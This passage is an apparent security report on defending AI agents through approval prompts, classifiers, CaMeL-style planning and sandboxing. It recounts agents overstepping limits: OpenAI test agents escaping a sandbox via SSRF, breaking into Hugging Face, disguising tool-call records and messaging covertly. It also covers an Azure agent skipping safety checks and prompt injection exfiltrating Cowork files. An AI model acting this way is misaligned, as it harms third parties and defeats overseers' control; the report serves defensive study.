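People seem to pay more attention to some approval requests than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The comparison isn't exact, because a plan contains more to disagree with, but it suggests that a few meaningful questions work better than many small ones. Approval also works only if the user understands the request, and Anthropic decided that it could not expect the office workers who use Claude Cowork to judge shell commands.

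### Asking a second model

Claude Code's auto mode gives most of these decisions to another model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. The harness allows tools that only read, and edits inside the project folder, without review.
2. It sends most other actions, including shell commands and web fetches, to a classifier that gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking.
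3. If the classifier objects, it considers the same action again, this time reasoning about it at length.
4. If it still objects, the harness blocks the action and tells the agent why, so that the agent can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of web pages and files. This partly addresses the worry that text that misleads the agent will also mislead the classifier, since the classifier never receives it. A separate probe screens web pages and files before they reach the agent. Without this context, however, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number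 or made it up.

In Anthropic's original tests, auto mode caught about 83% of overeager actions, which were real attempts by Claude to go beyond what the user had authorized. The tests included only 52 such attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 91%. Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat a request for Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. This is the problem of authority that Li and Zhao described, and giving the decision to a second model has not solved it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

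Auto mode still did far better than the paid testers. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic has an interest in a feature that lets customers run Claude for longer, but that can't explain such a large gap. The experiment does not show that auto mode beats a careful expert, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

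A reviewer also helps against prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned a test from the firm Trajectory Labs. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference is reasonable evidence of the harness's effect. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so auto mode had little room to improve the result. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

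Anthropic has also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A rule like this might have prevented the credential theft in February 2026, so Anthropic's view that only the environment could have stopped it seems a little too strong. But a classifier still has to recognise the action, so the environment would be more reliable.

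### OpenAI's tests after the July break-in

OpenAI tested its own harness after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were running without the safeguards that OpenAI gives customers. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that the production Codex harness and system prompt can cut a model's tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure to under 1% of the baseline, which used the simpler prompts it gives research models.

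This is a very large effect, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. If most of the improvement came from the prompt, then the model itself was behaving better, and the result belongs with the evidence on refusal. A third run with the production prompt and the old harness would help settle this.

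OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. This test was also preliminary and done after the event, so it doesn't show what the agents would have done after being blocked. They were unusually persistent, so some would probably have looked for another route. Missing even a few actions could also matter a lot if one of them got an agent out.

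### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

All of these controls let the model read untrusted text and then check what it does. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, instead prevents the text from choosing actions at all. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

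1. A "privileged" model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program that gets the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software in the harness, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter records that this address came from an untrusted email.
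5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a policy. It might send the reminder to a known address but ask the user about an unknown one.

An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step, because the model that chose the steps never reads the email. This protects an agent much like the separate slot that protects databases from SQL injection. The hidden instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, which was also a weakness of Willison's earlier two-model design. CaMeL deals with this by tagging each value with its source and who may read it. It calls these tags capabilities, but they describe data, unlike Hardy's capabilities, which grant access to a file.

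*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compared CaMeL with other defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. It used 15 models with public weights, 13 of them small.

| Defence | Successful attacks, out of 13,935 | Ordinary tasks completed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
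| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

Progent has the agent's own model write a list of permissions, and a mistake in the list can let an attack through. CaMeL has the model write a program, and a mistake there usually means that nothing runs. That is the safer way to fail, but it makes the agent less useful. One model failed to produce a working program in 68% of runs, and CaMeL completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agents.

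Other comparisons found a similar trade-off. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on an adapted version of CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that much of CaMeL's protection came from runs that also failed the user's task. In 4,706 of these 5,581 runs, the agent made at most two tool calls, so there was little activity to hijack. All three works propose rival designs and had to adapt CaMeL to their own set-ups, so their results may understate how well it can perform.

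Better models should lose less performance under CaMeL, since they write better programs. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL reduced performance much less for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 than for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the stronger models also needed CaMeL less, since even without it, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, so these results probably understate how much CaMeL would help against an attacker who adapts.

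A better model won't entirely remove CaMeL's loss of performance, because CaMeL must plan before it sees any data. If an email reveals that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can add it, while CaMeL can only follow branches already in its program. This is especially limiting for an agent that operates a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write long programs with about 40 branches each, to cover whatever might appear. Their version kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. It was also vulnerable to what they call branch steering, in which an attacker tricks the agent into taking a branch that already exists. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie notice that the plan tells the agent to click.

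### What has followed CaMeL

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that all used CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work and the third sent messages. The coordinator put a summary of the database into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated everything in them as the user's request. An instruction planted in the database could then turn the coordinator into a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority, and the messaging agent emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

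One solution is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On average across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with separate channels. Auto mode addresses the same problem by reviewing a task when one agent delegates it to another, because the receiving agent would otherwise treat it as the user's own request.

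Two other projects check the plan differently. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before any of it runs. If company policy requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network, the system can reject a plan that lacks the approval step and send it back to the model for repair. CapLite uses ordinary code, rather than the model, to derive the rules from the tool descriptions. It permits a payment or message only if the user's request states the recipient, the amount and similar details. That explains its perfect record against the attacks in the table, but it has to prompt the user whenever an address appears only in an email. It also doesn't control what a message says, so injected text could still affect an email to the right person.

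CaMeL does not protect users from their own requests, since the privileged model treats those requests as trusted. It would have followed the prompt that the employee pasted in February and planned the credential theft. A policy against sending credentials outside the company could still have stopped the last step, but someone would have had to write that policy. Willison doubts that ordinary users can write such policies well, and CaMeL's designers acknowledge that too many questions will tire users out. If a system asks about every unfamiliar address, users could end up approving requests with little attention, as they do in Claude Code.

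### Delay, computing and false alarms

Approval prompts take up users' attention and delay the work, because the agent stops until someone answers. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Fewer interruptions are convenient, but they also give users fewer chances to notice that the agent is no longer doing what they asked.

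Using a model to review actions takes extra computing. Auto mode limits this by skipping routine actions and reasoning at length only about those its quick check flags. In Xu and colleagues' test, CaMeL used more than three times as many tokens as the undefended agents, partly because it repeatedly had to repair broken programs. CapLite used fewer tokens than the undefended agents, so separating plans from data does not inherently increase token use.

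Each false alarm does little harm, but false alarms can easily outnumber real catches. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. If one call in 1,000 were an overstep, auto mode would catch about eight of the ten oversteps in 10,000 calls and block about 40 harmless actions, so roughly five blocks in six would be mistakes. A person would find it exhausting to deal with each one, but in auto mode the agent normally just tries another way. Anthropic added the slower check because the quick one alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, even though adding it lets more dangerous actions through.

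### Flaws in the harness's own code

A harness is software, and an attacker can exploit it without fooling the model. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to anything. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before it starts work there, but it read the folder's settings before asking, and those settings could make it run a command. A developer who opened a stranger's project to review it could therefore end up running the stranger's code before the question appeared.

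Neither the model's training nor the user's judgement could have helped, because the flaws took effect before either came into play. Anthropic fixed them by not reading such settings until the user accepts. It advises other developers to treat a newly opened project like a request from the internet. IMDSv1 relied on much the same mistaken assumption, that anything local is trustworthy.

Anthropic found that the parts it had built itself tended to be weaker than established isolation software, which skilled attackers have tested for years. That is worrying because most harnesses are new. Their controls also vary widely in quality. Hu Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, surveyed 70 agent projects and found that some combined broad powers with minimal controls. Many projects had moderate isolation, but few had rigorous auditing.

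### Can a layer that developers keep changing enforce limits?

NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* argues that the harness is the wrong place for a security guarantee. Developers design harnesses to be modified, with plugins and replaceable parts, so a harness cannot reliably prevent changes to itself. Rules in the harness also rely on assumptions about how models behave, which go out of date as models improve. NVIDIA accepts that the harness is the natural place to guide an agent, but wants the environment to have final authority. NVIDIA has some commercial interest in this view, since the post promotes its own software for isolating agents.

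The argument is strong for any harness that the agent can alter. An agent with a shell on the same machine may be able to edit the harness's settings, and auto mode's standard rules include one against agents changing their own permissions. A harness that runs on a separate machine, with code the agent cannot reach, is much less exposed. Code that blocks the deletion of an email until the user clicks to approve it works however the model behaves, as long as the model cannot change the code or delete the email another way. NVIDIA therefore goes too far when it says that every control at this level depends on the model's behavior.

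Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAFEHARNESS* for enforcing limits in the harness, because a guard outside it can check a tool call but not the poisoned web page that led to it, and so may allow the call. They built checks into each stage of the harness, which reduced attack success by about 42% and unsafe behaviour by about 38% on average. This shows that the extra information is useful, but the checks are far from a guarantee of safety, since more than half of the successful attacks remained.

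The design of auto mode is better evidence that context matters. Anthropic tried a classifier that saw only the agent's actions, as an outside guard would. It missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Letting the classifier see the task as well made it usable, though not stricter.

The harness can also check whether an agent has finished its work. Ng and colleagues want it to require evidence, such as a fresh run of the software's tests, before it accepts an agent's claim of success. They found that only 2 of 12 agent systems documented such a requirement. Much of their apparent opposition to NVIDIA's position is a difference in terminology, because they define the harness very broadly.

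NVIDIA is right about limits that nobody should be able to lift during a task, such as keeping an agent away from production credentials. Its argument is weaker for limits that change as the user makes decisions. For example, a harness could have enforced Summer Yue's instruction to wait by blocking each deletion until she approved it.

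## What does hardening the environment stop, and what does it cost?

A hardened environment limits the damage an agent can do, whether the cause is a user, the model or an attacker. It works best when someone can specify in advance what the agent should never reach. It does much less against an agent that misuses access it needs for its job. Hardening also removes some functions, adds new ways for a product to fail and requires a lot of engineering.

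### Five ways to limit an agent's reach

A process sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system places on a running program and anything that program starts. The program can open only certain files and has no direct route to the network. This is useful for an agent with a shell, because the operating system can block a script from opening a forbidden file even if the command that ran it looked harmless.

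The sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which announced the sandbox in Claude Code, explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's keys, and that an agent able to change any file could alter the system to give itself network access.

Programs in a process sandbox share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel may let them escape. A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel. A third option, gVisor, handles most of a program's requests itself, so few reach the real kernel. Anthropic tells developers not to assume a VM is safer than gVisor, because a VM is only as secure as the software that simulates its hardware.

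Egress control usually means a proxy that relays traffic only to sites on an allowlist. The proxy can also protect the metadata service. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's proxy looks up the address of each allowed name and refuses the connection if the name resolves only to local addresses, including the metadata service's. The proxy checks each new connection, so it should apply the same check to a redirect to another site, which MLflow's webhooks did not do.

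A proxy can also hold the agent's credentials and add them to outgoing requests. In the web version of Claude Code, the sandbox has only a narrow credential for Anthropic's relay. The relay checks each request, for example to confirm that the agent is sending code only to the agreed branch of a project. It then attaches the real GitHub token, so the agent can use the token without being able to leak it.

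Credentials that must enter the sandbox should grant few permissions and expire soon. Cowork gives each session its own token with fewer rights than the user's, and revoking it leaves the user's token working. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says these tokens expire within hours in cloud sessions. Narrow permissions probably give more protection than expiry, which is a weak limit on its own because the intruder at Capital One needed only about a day to copy the data.

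| Mechanism | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Files and network routes that a command can use | Damage inside the workspace; kernel flaws |
| Virtual machine | Access to the rest of the computer | Damage to folders shared with the VM |
| Egress control | Where data can go | Misuse of an approved site |
| Credentials outside the sandbox | Theft of the key | Misuse of the key through the proxy |
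| Short-lived, narrow tokens | How long and how widely a stolen key works | Damage within those limits |

These mechanisms work the same way whatever leads the agent to misuse its access. Suppose a developer's laptop has a file of cloud keys. The developer might paste in a prompt that sends the keys to a stranger, as an employee did in Anthropic's February exercise. The model might find the keys while fixing a bug and use them to get around an obstacle. An attacker might plant instructions in a web page. If the agent's tools can't open the file, all of these fail. If the tools can open it but the proxy refuses unknown sites, the keys can't go straight to a stranger, although the model could still use them at an approved site. If the file contains only a token that can read one storage bucket for an hour, stealing it does limited harm.

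### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation for each of its three main agent products. The choice depends largely on whether the users can judge what the agent is about to do. Anthropic described these designs in May 2026:

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | Anyone using the chat service | Developer | Office worker |
| Isolation | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Operating-system sandbox on the user's machine | VM on the user's machine |
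| What the agent's code can reach | Temporary files | Most files to read, the project folder to write; new sites need approval | Folders the user selects; approved sites |
| Must the user understand shell commands? | No | Yes | No |
| Start-up cost | Starting a container | Very little | Starting a whole VM |

The claude.ai design carries the least risk for the user's machine, because no code runs there. It is also the least capable, since the agent has no lasting workspace and can't reach the user's files. Anthropic's security work on this product focused mostly on protecting its own servers and isolating customers from one another.

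Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code after users tired of approving every step. In internal use, it cut permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), the Japanese version of the launch post. That figure measures convenience. Fewer prompts may also lead people to read the remaining ones more carefully, but the figure doesn't measure how many accidents the sandbox prevented. Customers may also see a different reduction if they don't work the way Anthropic's staff do.

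The sandbox is also weaker by default than its description suggests. It is off until the user turns it on, and it covers only shell commands. Those commands can read credential files unless the user has listed the files to protect. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless someone has changed that setting. Few owners of Amazon machines changed the IMDSv1 default, so many developers probably leave the sandbox off.

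Even with the sandbox on, the default settings might not have stopped the February theft. The command could have read the employee's Amazon keys. When it tried to contact the unfamiliar address, Claude Code would normally have asked for approval from the employee who had just pasted in the prompt. A stricter setting, which refuses unlisted sites without asking, would have blocked the upload. By this report's test for classifying controls, only the stricter setting counts as part of the environment, because a mistaken approval can't bypass it.

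Anthropic wanted a boundary for Cowork that didn't depend on approval from the office workers who use it. Only the folders the user selects are visible inside the VM, and the user's keys stay outside it. A folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable with deletion switched off.

At first the whole agent ran inside the VM, and Cowork stopped working whenever the VM failed to start. Anthropic moved the harness out and left only code execution inside, so the agent could still answer the user and help diagnose the problem. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because code still runs inside the VM. That reasoning is fair for code, but in this version the agent's file tools and web fetches run directly on the user's computer, behind permission checks in the application. The harness now enforces the limits on these tools instead of the environment, and a bug in its checks could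 expose files outside the selected folders.

In July 2026 the security firm Accomplish AI showed that Cowork could escape its local VM on a Mac and read the user's files and credentials, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. Anthropic closed the report as "informative", the same word Amazon had used about AgentCore, and did not issue a direct fix. The next version ran in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem for anyone who runs it there.

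Since 6 October 2026, new Cowork tasks on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run only in the cloud, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. Anthropic presents this mainly as a convenience, since work continues when the laptop is closed. The change also brings Cowork much closer to the claude.ai design. Each session gets a temporary sandbox that can't reach private networks or metadata addresses, and all its traffic goes through a proxy that it can't reconfigure. The drawback for users is that Anthropic's servers now process the local files that the agent opens.

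### The Cowork leak through an approved site

Cowork's proxy let the VM contact only approved sites, which had to include Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude. The security firm PromptArmor found a way to steal files through that API, as Willison reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (14 January 2026).

The attack began with a file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's API was on its list of permitted destinations, so the files ended up in the attacker's account.

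The VM and the proxy both worked as designed, but the rule was too coarse because it specified a server and not whose account on that server could receive the files. Anthropic's API answers prompts and also stores files for anyone with an account, so approving its address allowed both. Tymshare had made a similar mistake when it let its compiler write to a whole directory in order to update one file. Docker's *Policies* similarly warns sandbox users that approving github.com also permits access to anything GitHub users have put there.

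Anthropic fixed the leak with another proxy, inside the VM, that reads the traffic to Anthropic's API. This proxy passes only requests with the token issued to that VM, so a request with the attacker's key fails. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the caller, presumably to prevent an attack much like server-side request forgery.

Anthropic couldn't easily make this check on its own servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer's program. Only the VM has information about where the request started. But code that takes over the VM might be able to tamper with a proxy inside it. A proxy outside the sandbox, like the one in Cowork's cloud version, doesn't have that weakness.

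Checking the account is also harder than checking the address, because most web traffic is encrypted. A proxy can read the site's name without decrypting the traffic. To read the request, it has to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, and the owner has to install a certificate so that programs in the sandbox accept this. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't decrypt traffic by default, and Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that code inside may therefore be able to reach servers that aren't on the list.

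Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that, according to PromptArmor, researchers had found the same weakness in Claude Code in October 2025 and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Anthropic advised users to keep sensitive files away from the agent, which is difficult with a product made to work on people's files. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic began preparing an update to the VM after PromptArmor's report on Cowork.

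### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent does site reliability engineering, the work of keeping cloud services running. It reads logs, investigates faults and can change live systems. Microsoft has deployed more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services. After the product had been in production for a year, Microsoft described four failures, none involving an attacker, that led it to rebuild the product.

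| What the agent did | What Microsoft changed |
|---|---|
| When its GitHub token expired, it worked out the login procedure from the harness's source code and had a researcher complete the login | Moved the harness and the real credentials out of reach of the agent's code |
| It had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test image to a free public website | Blocked outgoing traffic by default |
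| It came across a customer's credential, repeated it in its report and stored it in memory, along with a reminder not to use it | Began an internal trial of removing secrets from tool results |
| It shut down a VM after three of five safety checks, because the logging service had failed | Requires a person to approve every change; is developing a risk check |

In the old design, the harness, the credentials and the agent's code shared one machine, so the agent could read, and could have changed, the program that was supposed to limit it. NVIDIA's argument against relying on the harness applies well to that design. In the new design, the harness runs separately and each agent's commands run in a microVM, where the agent can freely install software and start programs.

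The tools in the microVM still need to log in to other services. When a tool requests a credential, it gets a placeholder that works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. The proxy checks these limits, then replaces the placeholder with a real credential before the request leaves. A placeholder for one code project doesn't work for another project on the same site, so the access is much narrower than approving the whole site.

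This wouldn't by itself stop a leak like Cowork's, in which the attacker supplied the key. The proxy would also have to reject credentials it hadn't issued, as Anthropic's now does.

Several people can share one Azure SRE Agent, which creates a confused deputy problem. A junior user could use the agent to do things their own role doesn't allow, or teach it something that later affects an administrator's session. Microsoft therefore selects the agent's tools, memory and credentials based on the role of the person asking, before the model starts work. The agent may have less authority than that person, but never more.

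Microsoft still finds gaps. One that it recently closed let the agent carry out a blocked action by using a different tool, which breaks Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of checking every access. Microsoft's account makes a good case that the new limits fit the failures, but it doesn't compare failure rates before and after the rebuild, so we can't tell from it how many failures remain.

### What isolation costs

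Sandboxing breaks some tools. Docker, which many developers use to run software in containers, doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs can't connect through its proxy. A developer can exempt a tool, but then the tool and anything the agent can make it do run with the developer's full access. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, Cowork's cloud version discards working files that Claude doesn't hand back, may be slower with very large files, and can reach the user's computer only while the desktop app is open.

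Isolation also adds a component that can break. When Cowork's local VM is down, the file and web tools keep working but the agent can't run code. Claude Code, by contrast, keeps running when its sandbox is unavailable. That lets the developer keep working, but it is the wrong way to fail if the sandbox is there for security. An organisation can set Claude Code not to start in that case.

Start-up time is less of a problem than it used to be. Firecracker, which runs microVMs, can start one in under 125 milliseconds. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that separating the harness from the sandbox also helps, because the model can begin work before the sandbox is ready. *Anthropic Managed Agents*, an outside summary of this work, says that the median delay fell by 60% and the 95th percentile by more than 90%. In this case, much of the delay came from how Anthropic had arranged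 the parts, which it could change without weakening the isolation.

A VM that confines an agent also prevents security software from monitoring it. Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) programs, which watch each computer for signs of an attack. These programs can detect Cowork's VM as a single process but can't inspect what happens inside it. Administrators can collect logs of what the agent did, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Moving the agent to the cloud doesn't help, because the company has no EDR on the machines there.

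Customers can also struggle to tell how much protection a sandboxing product provides. Willison (2026) complains that makers of these products rarely document them thoroughly enough for him to know how far to trust them, though he praises Anthropic's account of its own sandboxing.

Hardening the environment can take a large AI developer considerable engineering time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort, begun in early April, that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work while product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work, and Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data.

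Isolating agents takes fewer than 150 engineers, since much of that team's work had other purposes, including protecting the models from thieves. A company that uses ready-made isolation should need far fewer people. Even a team of this size overlooked the environments where outside partners test Anthropic's models.

### The case for starting with the environment

Anthropic recommends containing an agent through its environment first and improving the model's behaviour second. The main reason is that the model's defences will sometimes fail, and a firm boundary still limits the damage when they do. Better models still need this boundary because, as Microsoft points out, they make mistakes rarer but don't reduce the harm a single mistake can do. More capable agents also tend to get more access, which increases that harm.

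A firm boundary can also make an agent more useful, because people can let it work unattended if the worst it can do is damage a copy of a project.

Anthropic also argues that established isolation software already exists and, up to May 2026, had held up better than Anthropic's own additions, such as the Cowork proxy. The VM escape two months later weakens this argument somewhat, but established software is still the safer choice.

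The main objection to relying on the environment is that its limits can't distinguish harmful uses of permitted access from proper ones. A network rule that lets an agent send email also lets it send an email it shouldn't. The agent in Summer Yue's inbox used a permission that she presumably wanted it to have, but used it too early.

Narrower permissions partly address this objection. Anthropic's API permitted uploading files to a stranger's account until the fix. Giving an agent a folder it can't delete files from, or a credential for only one branch of a project, also narrows what it is permitted to do. But someone has to anticipate the misuse, and each extra rule takes more work to write and maintain.

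The environment can also make mistakes reversible, which doesn't require judging which actions are mistakes. Anthropic suggests a file system that stores the agent's changes in a separate layer, so the user can review them before they are applied to the originals. This works very well for documents and code, but it doesn't help with emails or payments, which are hard to take back.

The VM that Microsoft's agent shut down is a harder case, because the agent had the authority to shut it down but skipped two of the five checks. Microsoft could run the checks in code outside the agent and release the credential only if all five passed. That would suit a routine job, where somebody can list the checks in advance. Nobody can do that for an unfamiliar fault, so Microsoft wants an independent guard that assesses the operation, its target and the evidence for it. Microsoft describes this guard as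 the least settled part of its design. For now the agent can read freely, but a person has to approve each change, and the platform blocks all deletions.

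## What did the agent break-ins of 2026 show about each layer?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had turned off most of its safeguards in the model and the harness for the test, so containment depended almost entirely on the environment. Several of the environment's limits held, but the agents got around them through a service they were allowed to use and then, at Hugging Face, through credentials that gave far too much access.

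### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents have to exploit a specified software flaw. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and others used an unreleased research model trained to be very persistent. They had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service OpenAI ran. Artifactory could fetch files from the internet, so a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw could let an agent make it send internet requests that the agent couldn't send itself. A program misused in this way is called a confused deputy.

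Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face published its own reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

- **26 May:** Agents in training used SSRF in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed some of this forbidden access.
- **26 June:** Agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over Artifactory.
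- **5 and 6 July:** Artifactory had stopped working under the agents' traffic. OpenAI discovered the compromise, rebuilt the service and blocked the routes it knew about.
- **8 July:** A day after testing resumed, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service.
- **11 July:** Agents ran code on Hugging Face's machines and obtained temporary credentials from the metadata service.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face cut the agents off.
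- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that an unidentified AI agent had broken in.
- **19 July:** Agents took over part of OpenAI's own research systems. An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking about its own data. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI later asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

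The agents did little harm compared with the access they gained. Hugging Face's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists five customer datasets the agents reached, all apparently related to the test. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models or datasets. But OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories, so an intruder with a different aim could have done much more harm.

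Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. But METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, read the agents' reasoning and found that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but believed that a second check would catch them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

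METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board in Artifactory, though OpenAI had meant to keep them all separate. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR's account of the motive is probably better than Hugging Face's, because Hugging Face had only the agents' actions as evidence. METR's account is still limited, because its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable".

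### What was off, what failed and what held

| Layer | Switched off | Failed | Held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Production system prompt; classifiers that screen requests | Agents' judgement about what was in scope | Some restraint about destructive actions |
| Harness | Automatic review of tool calls | Accuracy of some tool-call records | Little evidence |
| OpenAI's environment | Nothing reported | Package service; shared credential; sandbox | Block on direct internet access |
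| Hugging Face's environment | Nothing reported | Dataset software; broad roles; keys stored together | Address allowlist; the machine's own narrow permissions; check on build scripts |

OpenAI turned the safeguards off to measure the models' full capabilities, so the incident is poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would attack another company. It is better evidence that a model can recognise a limit and ignore it. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents often recognised that hacking real companies was outside their assignment, and most continued anyway. One reasoned that its peers were already doing so and that the task was impossible.

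The agents still showed some restraint. Axios describes one that would not delete or reboot Hugging Face's systems because of the "huge ethical risks", although it kept using its stolen access. *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by the identity-security company Delinea, notes that the agents sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only tests whether the command would work. They may have held back to avoid doing harm, or just to avoid being noticed.

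The break-ins barely tested the harness, since its automatic reviewer was off. OpenAI's later tests suggest that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had made some tool calls appear to run one command while they ran another, which could have been a problem for a reviewer too. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors read. Both findings could be true if the logs correctly recorded the command sent by the harness but the agent's machine ran something else. A harness can check what an agent requests, but it is harder to confirm what happens on a machine the agent controls.

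OpenAI's network limit did better than the sandbox. On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly. The outbound controls blocked the attempt, even though another part of the environment had already failed. The agent then got out through Artifactory. Both this escape and Claude Cowork's leak happened because a permitted destination could do more than the rule's author intended.

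OpenAI had also given many agents the same Artifactory credential, which let them leave messages for one another without exploiting any flaw. Removing that credential in July did not stop the messages because, as METR explains, agents could still write them with the minimal permissions they needed to install packages. A service that many agents share needs to keep their activity separate, or it can connect agents that the network is supposed to isolate.

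At Hugging Face, the first failures were in the software that processes users' datasets. One flaw exposed files from the container where the software ran, and another let the agents run their own code there. An allowlist restricted which web addresses the software could fetch but did not cover local files. This is another failure of complete mediation, Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that a system should check every access.

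Narrow permissions can limit what an agent does with stolen credentials, but another role can easily undermine them. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol stole temporary credentials for one of the machines in a cluster, a group of machines that run containers together. OpenAI reports that the agent could read information about that machine and the container on it, but the cluster rejected its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

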